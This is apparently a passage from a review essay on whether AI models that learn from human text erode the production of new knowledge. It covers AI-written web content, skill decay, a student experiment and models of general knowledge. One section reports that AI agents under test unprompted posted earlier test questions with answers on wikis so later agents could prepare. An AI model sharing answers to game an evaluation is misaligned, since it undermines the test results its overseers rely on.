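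Most of the lost posts were therefore probably repeats. Han and colleagues found that easy questions declined mainly in subjects the forum had already covered heavily, such as loops and other basic features of Python. A beginner who asks about these usually learns something that thousands of people have already written down.

Repeated questions still have some use, because nobody knows in advance which answers are out of date. If a new version of Python changes how a command works, someone who asks the old question again may be the first to find that the old answer fails. An AI that follows the majority needs several such reports before it changes its answer.

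New information comes mainly from answers rather than questions. In *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) looked at who wrote answers in the year before ChatGPT's release and the year after. People who had mostly answered questions wrote fewer answers after the release. They asked roughly as many questions as before, but more of these were about new topics. People who had mostly asked questions wrote more answers. Their answers became more similar to ChatGPT's, and askers accepted a smaller share of them.

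So the people best able to contribute new information contributed less, and some of the text that replaced theirs was probably copied from a model. The study ends in November 2023, before most of the decline.

None of this measures h. A programmer can solve a problem alone and never post the solution, or may have moved to another site or a company's private chat. Han and colleagues cite research that found no comparable decline on Reddit, where people come more for social contact. But Kim and colleagues point out a clear disadvantage of learning in private conversations with an AI: no community examines what people learn or keeps it in a searchable archive.

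Le's model leaves out this gap between finding out and publishing because it assumes that a learner writes as much as an asker. If each learner in the running example published only a fifth as much as an asker, 41% of people would have to be learners, instead of 12%, to keep the AI right 70% of the time. So even if many people found things out, few of their discoveries might reach the AI.

### How much of the web models have written

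The best current evidence for s comes from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), who estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* how much text on the web was written by AI models. They ran 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that developers use to train models, through programs that detect AI writing. They then corrected for the programs' errors, using pages from before 2022 to estimate how often the programs mistake human writing for a model's.

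About 24% of web pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It was lowest, at about 12%, on the sites at the centre of the web's network of links, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. It was about 28% on the small sites at the edge, which have few links.

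These figures describe all the pages in the archive, old and new. The share among new pages is probably higher, but the available estimates vary with what they count:

- *DeGenTWeb* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Ahrefs, a company that sells tools for search marketing, which found that 74% of new pages included some AI content.
- Among 186,000 newspaper articles from the summer of 2025, about 9% contained detectable AI text, according to an audit that Visokay and colleagues cite.
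- The marketing firm Graphite found that the AI share of new English-language articles rose sharply at first and then stayed roughly level from early 2025 to early 2026. This is compatible with a growing share of the whole web, since pages from before ChatGPT make up less of the archive as new ones arrive.

In the running example, the equilibrium share of learners would rise from 12% to 16% if s were 0.24, and to 47% if s were 0.74. With a checking cost of 0.05, an s of 0.24 would raise the share of checkers from 68% to 90%. According to Section 7, once s reaches about 0.32, the AI can't stay 93% accurate even if everyone checks. At a rise of 8.1 points a year, the web would reach that level in the second half of 2027.

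However, the share of pages with AI text doesn't measure s well. If someone measures the water quality in a bay and has a model tidy up the report, the page counts as AI text even though its information is new. A page also counts as human when its author only repeats a chatbot's answer in his own words. The first error overstates s and the second overstates the fresh share, and nobody knows which is larger. Developers also choose and weight the pages they train on. A developer who favoured the most central sites would start from about 12% rather than 24%, but would also lose the small sites where a local club or business posts things that nobody else has written down.

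## AI that tests the world itself, and human skills that decay

The calculations so far assume that an AI model only copies, so people must supply all new information. But an AI system can also run a program, take a measurement or search for a proof. If it got its answers this way, fewer people might need to find things out for themselves. The calculations also assume that someone who has asked an AI for years can go back to finding things out for themselves as easily as before. If that is wrong, people may be unable to take over when the AI fails.

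### When the AI does its own finding out

In another simulation, Collins and colleagues let the AI sometimes look for the right behaviour itself instead of adopting the population's average. They varied how often its attempts succeeded and how large a penalty each attempt carried. The AI made more attempts when the penalty was smaller.

When the AI learned with little effort and usually succeeded, the population's understanding rose well above the level it reached with an AI that only copied, whether or not people tested the AI's answers. When the AI learned with little effort but was often wrong, understanding was worse unless people could override the AI.

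In this simulation, the AI doesn't affect how well people do when they find things out alone. The average can therefore fall below their level only while some people keep asking the AI when they would do better to find out for themselves. Similarly, the students in Section 8 who got no feedback kept trusting an adviser that was always wrong.

We can add an AI of this kind to the running example. Suppose that before each release it tests a share g of all facts, always correctly, and learns the rest from text that people write. Its tests do the same work as the learners' text, so the fresh share becomes

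g + (1 - g)h.

The AI's accuracy settles at 70% when the fresh share is 12%, as before. If the AI tests 5% of the facts, about 8% of people still learn on their own, and the AI is still right only 70% of the time because its discoveries replace those that people would have made. Once the AI tests more than 12% of the facts, nobody has a reason to learn alone, and its accuracy starts to rise. It reaches 83% when the AI tests a quarter of the facts and 90% when it tests half.

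Unreliable tests increase the share of people who must be learners. If the AI tests a quarter of the facts but gets half of those wrong, 39% of people must be learners to keep the AI right 70% of the time, about three times as many as with an AI that only copies.

It isn't always obvious whether an AI is testing the world or copying. Collins and colleagues list searching the web as a way for an AI to learn individually, alongside running code and acting in the physical world. But a search is individual learning only if it leads to a source with first-hand knowledge, such as a shop that publishes its own prices. If it leads to a page that repeats last year's prices, the AI is still copying, even though the search is new.

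### Proofs that a computer can check

An AI learns more reliably on its own when it can detect its mistakes. Acemoglu and colleagues, in their paper on knowledge collapse, therefore distinguish subjects where a program can score each attempt from those where checking is slow or expensive. In the first kind, which includes games, formal proofs and the search for faster algorithms, an AI can produce new knowledge without human data. In the second, AI models are more likely to end up learning from text that AI models wrote.

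Mathematics currently offers examples of both. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, many with machine-checked proofs. These proofs are written in a formal language, so a simple program can confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. Anyone can easily repeat the check without relying on the judgement of the AI that produced the proof. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims, but that usually takes less work than following the whole argument.

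Nobody has yet established that the AI's results in the manuscripts without such a proof are true, or that they can be checked quickly. A specialist may need weeks to work through a long argument.

Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case because theorems stay true, so Rogers's problem would not arise even if only people could find proofs. An AI's success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence about how well it could keep up with changes in prices, laws or medical practice.

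### Whether AI agents investigate or copy each other

AI agents, which carry out a series of actions on their own, can look things up and can also use what other agents have found. An incident in 2026 left a detailed record of agents doing both. Between 24 May and 22 June, a few small German wikis received about 15,000 edits, nearly all from agents that OpenAI was testing.

In most of the tests, an agent answered a series of timed questions that required figures from public statistics sites. Agents that had reached a later question posted the earlier ones with their answers, so others taking the same test could prepare. Nobody had told them to cooperate. Each agent ran for about an hour and kept no memory afterwards, so later agents could learn from earlier ones only through the wiki.

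De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, analysed the edits made under 1,201 usernames. They looked at which page each agent wrote on, what it called itself and how it worded its messages. For all three choices, agents picked an option about as often as it appeared in what they could see. For example, if two of the last ten usernames contained the word "Scout", about two in ten newcomers used it too.

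For the wording, De Marzo and colleagues took 17 pairs of competing expressions, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth question. If a share ρ of the uses on a page had form A, the next agent wrote form A with probability

μ_A + (1 - μ_A - μ_B)ρ.

Here μ_A and μ_B are the chances that an agent writes one form or the other regardless of what it sees. Their sum averaged only 0.09 for terms that agents had coined on the wiki, but 0.28 for habits such as capitalisation. De Marzo and colleagues attribute the choices agents make regardless of what they see to how the model writes by default. Other agents running on that model would have the same habits, so even these choices aren't independent judgements.

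The study measures conventions, not whether the shared answers were right. Copying a convention is usually sensible because a common name for a question helps everyone, whichever name they choose. But copying a figure is useful only if the first agent looked it up correctly, and a thousand agents repeating it add no new observations.

So the agents did both, but we can't tell much from their number about how much they found out. De Marzo and colleagues warn that whoever writes first on such a page can steer later agents, including by making claims about the right answer. In the running example, g should include only the facts that agents test for themselves, however many agents pass the results on.

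### When asking makes people worse at finding out

Collins and colleagues examined the second assumption with a simulation in which each use of the AI reduces a person's chance of finding things out by a tenth, and the lost skill never returns. Someone who starts with a 63% chance of success has a 30% chance after seven uses.

Everyone in this simulation could test the AI's answer and, if it failed, try to work out the answer themselves. When they could copy only the AI, their understanding settled below the level it would have reached if using the AI did not erode their skills. When they could also learn from other people, which took more effort but left their skills intact, their understanding stayed high. A population that began at the low level gradually stopped using the AI and recovered.

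The simulation assumes the loss of a tenth per use, so it is more useful for showing how skill loss could remain hidden than for estimating its size. Suppose the right behaviour changes in 1% of periods and everyone has used the AI seven times. By the formula for critical social learners in Section 3, about 98% of people are still right on average, compared with 99% before their skills declined. The difference is much larger just after a change, when there is no correct behaviour to copy. Only 30% then find the new behaviour at once, instead of 63%, and one period later 51% are right instead of 86%.

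In *Cognitive Debt*, a preliminary theory without data, Meng (2026) proposes that people might lower their estimate of the risk each time nothing goes wrong during the quiet periods, and so leave more of their thinking to AI. Their ability to work without it would decline, but they would discover this only when the AI failed. Meng also assumes that deliberate practice without AI can rebuild the ability, a possibility that the simulation by Collins and colleagues leaves out.

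In the running example, losing skill would raise c, the cost of finding out. Suppose years of asking the AI raised c from 0.3 to 0.4 for everyone. If nobody checked, the AI's accuracy and the mean payoff would settle at 0.60, below the 0.70 from before the AI arrived, and the share of learners would fall from 12% to 8%. If people could check an answer at a cost of 0.05, accuracy and mean payoff would drop only from 0.93 to 0.92. Easy checks therefore protect well against this kind of skill loss, provided people don't also lose the ability to check.

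### What students learned with a chatbot

Using AI doesn't always weaken people. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, randomly assigned 211 undergraduates to study an unfamiliar topic (blockchain technology, carbon capture or gene editing) with or without AI. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about the topic and write an essay, and then took a test without any help.

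Students who had been able to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an unaided test than the others, who averaged 56.3%. About a week later, when nobody could use AI, they scored 3.9 points above the others' average of 50.0% on another test and also wrote better essays.

Contractor and Reyes explain the gain partly by how students spent their time. Students with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and searching for information. Most chatbot users asked it to explain things. The few who mainly had it write for them submitted better essays in the first session, but that advantage had disappeared a week later.

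The comparison between kinds of use is much weaker evidence than the main result, because students chose how to use the chatbot and only 9% of users, probably about seven people, mainly had it write for them. The time limit also matters, because outside the experiment a student whose essay is finished in five minutes may stop studying.

Other experiments have produced different results. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by Shen and Tamkin in which software developers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library. Those who had access to AI did substantially worse on a later test without it. Contractor and Reyes also cite a study in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not that of junior ones.

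The student experiment is good evidence against the idea that every use of AI reduces what a person can do alone. But it tested knowledge of one topic after a single session, not whether students who rely on AI for years can still investigate a new question.

### Accurate advice that leaves people worse off

People can also end up worse off without losing any skill, if they stop producing knowledge that others need. Acemoglu and colleagues argue this using the model described in Section 6, in which the effort to learn produces both specific knowledge for the learner and general knowledge for everyone.

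Each person has to estimate two numbers, one that is the same for everyone and one that applies only to them. In the simplest version, they gain 1 if both estimates are close enough and nothing otherwise. The stock of general knowledge, X, is the precision of the shared estimate, which means one divided by the variance of its error. If everyone makes an effort e, the next period's stock X′ is given by

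1/X′ = 1/(X + Ke) + Σ².

K is the amount of shared information that each unit of effort produces, and Σ² measures how far the general truth drifts between periods. AI advice improves only the estimate of the personal number, so people make less effort as the advice gets better.

The table applies these equations to illustrative values, with K at 10 and Σ² at 0.25. Effort reduces a person's payoff by e²/2, so the effort they choose falls by 1% when the return to effort falls by 1%. Without effort or advice, a person's estimate of their own number has a precision of 1, and each unit of effort or AI precision adds 1.

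| Precision of the AI's advice | Right about the general number | Right about their own number | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 83% | 72% | 0.58 |
| 1 | 76% | 85% | 0.65 |
| 3 | 61% | 95% | 0.58 |
| 6 | 39% | 99% | 0.38 |

Moderately accurate advice makes people better off, because they gain more from knowing their own case than they lose in general knowledge. With very accurate advice, they know almost everything about their own case but have too little general knowledge to use that information.

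### Whether effort has to fall sharply

Complete collapse happens only if people cut their effort sharply when it becomes less rewarding (Section 6). Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, call this response the model's "unmeasured linchpin" and expect it to vary widely between occupations. They propose measuring it by introducing AI assistants to different teams at different times and recording how much each team still contributes in public. Researchers would also have to check that people hadn't just moved their contributions somewhere private.

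But AI can leave people worse off than they would be without it even when their effort responds much less sharply. The table sets ε, Section 6's measure of this response, to 1, whereas complete collapse requires ε above 4. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that when ε is below 4, the payoff still falls towards zero as the advice approaches perfect accuracy. Their proof assumes that people know a certain minimum about their own case beforehand.

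A stronger objection is that AI may add to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi point to AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures are now available to all biologists. AI could also help a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report, so the same effort yields more shared knowledge.

In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, if AI produces some general knowledge without human effort, the stock can no longer fall to zero, although more accurate personal advice still reduces it. AI could also let each person draw on what more people have learned. But as the precision of its advice, τ, increases, human effort shrinks roughly in proportion to exp(-ετ/2). If sharing grows more slowly than effort shrinks, general knowledge still disappears as the advice approaches perfection.

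In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model includes no one whose main purpose is to maintain general knowledge. She compares such people to grandmothers, who in many societies help younger relatives survive long after they have stopped having children. Experienced practitioners could similarly keep auditing and correcting what AI models produce, even if they didn't need the answers themselves.

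A few such people could make a large difference. In the table's last row, suppose that dedicated people supply a tenth of the shared information that everyone produced without AI. The chance of being right about the general number then rises from 39% to 63%, and the payoff rises from 0.38 to 0.62, slightly more than without AI. Doubling K, so that everyone's remaining effort yields twice as much shared information, would raise the payoff only to 0.47, because so little effort remains.

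Where general knowledge could collapse, Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could withhold AI advice until that knowledge recovers, then permanently limit the advice's accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi reply that no developer wants to make its own product worse, and that governments would struggle to enforce such a limit across borders. They prefer better sharing of knowledge that people have already validated. Paying some people to keep producing knowledge looks more promising when the AI's advice is already very accurate, at least with these illustrative values.

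### Which questions depend on which assumption

An AI's own tests can replace human learners when they give a clear result quickly, as when it runs a program or checks a formal proof. Testing whether a diet prevents heart disease takes longer, because somebody has to follow the people eating it for years. Until an AI can run such studies itself, it depends on what people record, and the required shares of learners in Section 6 still apply. An AI can check a shop's opening hours itself only if the shop publishes them or the AI can telephone and ask.

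Loss of skill hardly matters for checking a shop's opening hours, because anyone can walk there, however much they have used AI. It matters much more for diagnosing illness, because doctors need years of training to correct an AI's wrong diagnosis and may need that training even to act on a correct one. Medicine therefore needs people who keep practising without AI, as well as people who publish what they find.

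Both assumptions matter in programming. If an AI runs and tests its own code, fewer people need to check whether the code works. But someone still has to decide what to test, and a programmer who can no longer read code is unlikely to notice a security hole that the tests don't cover.
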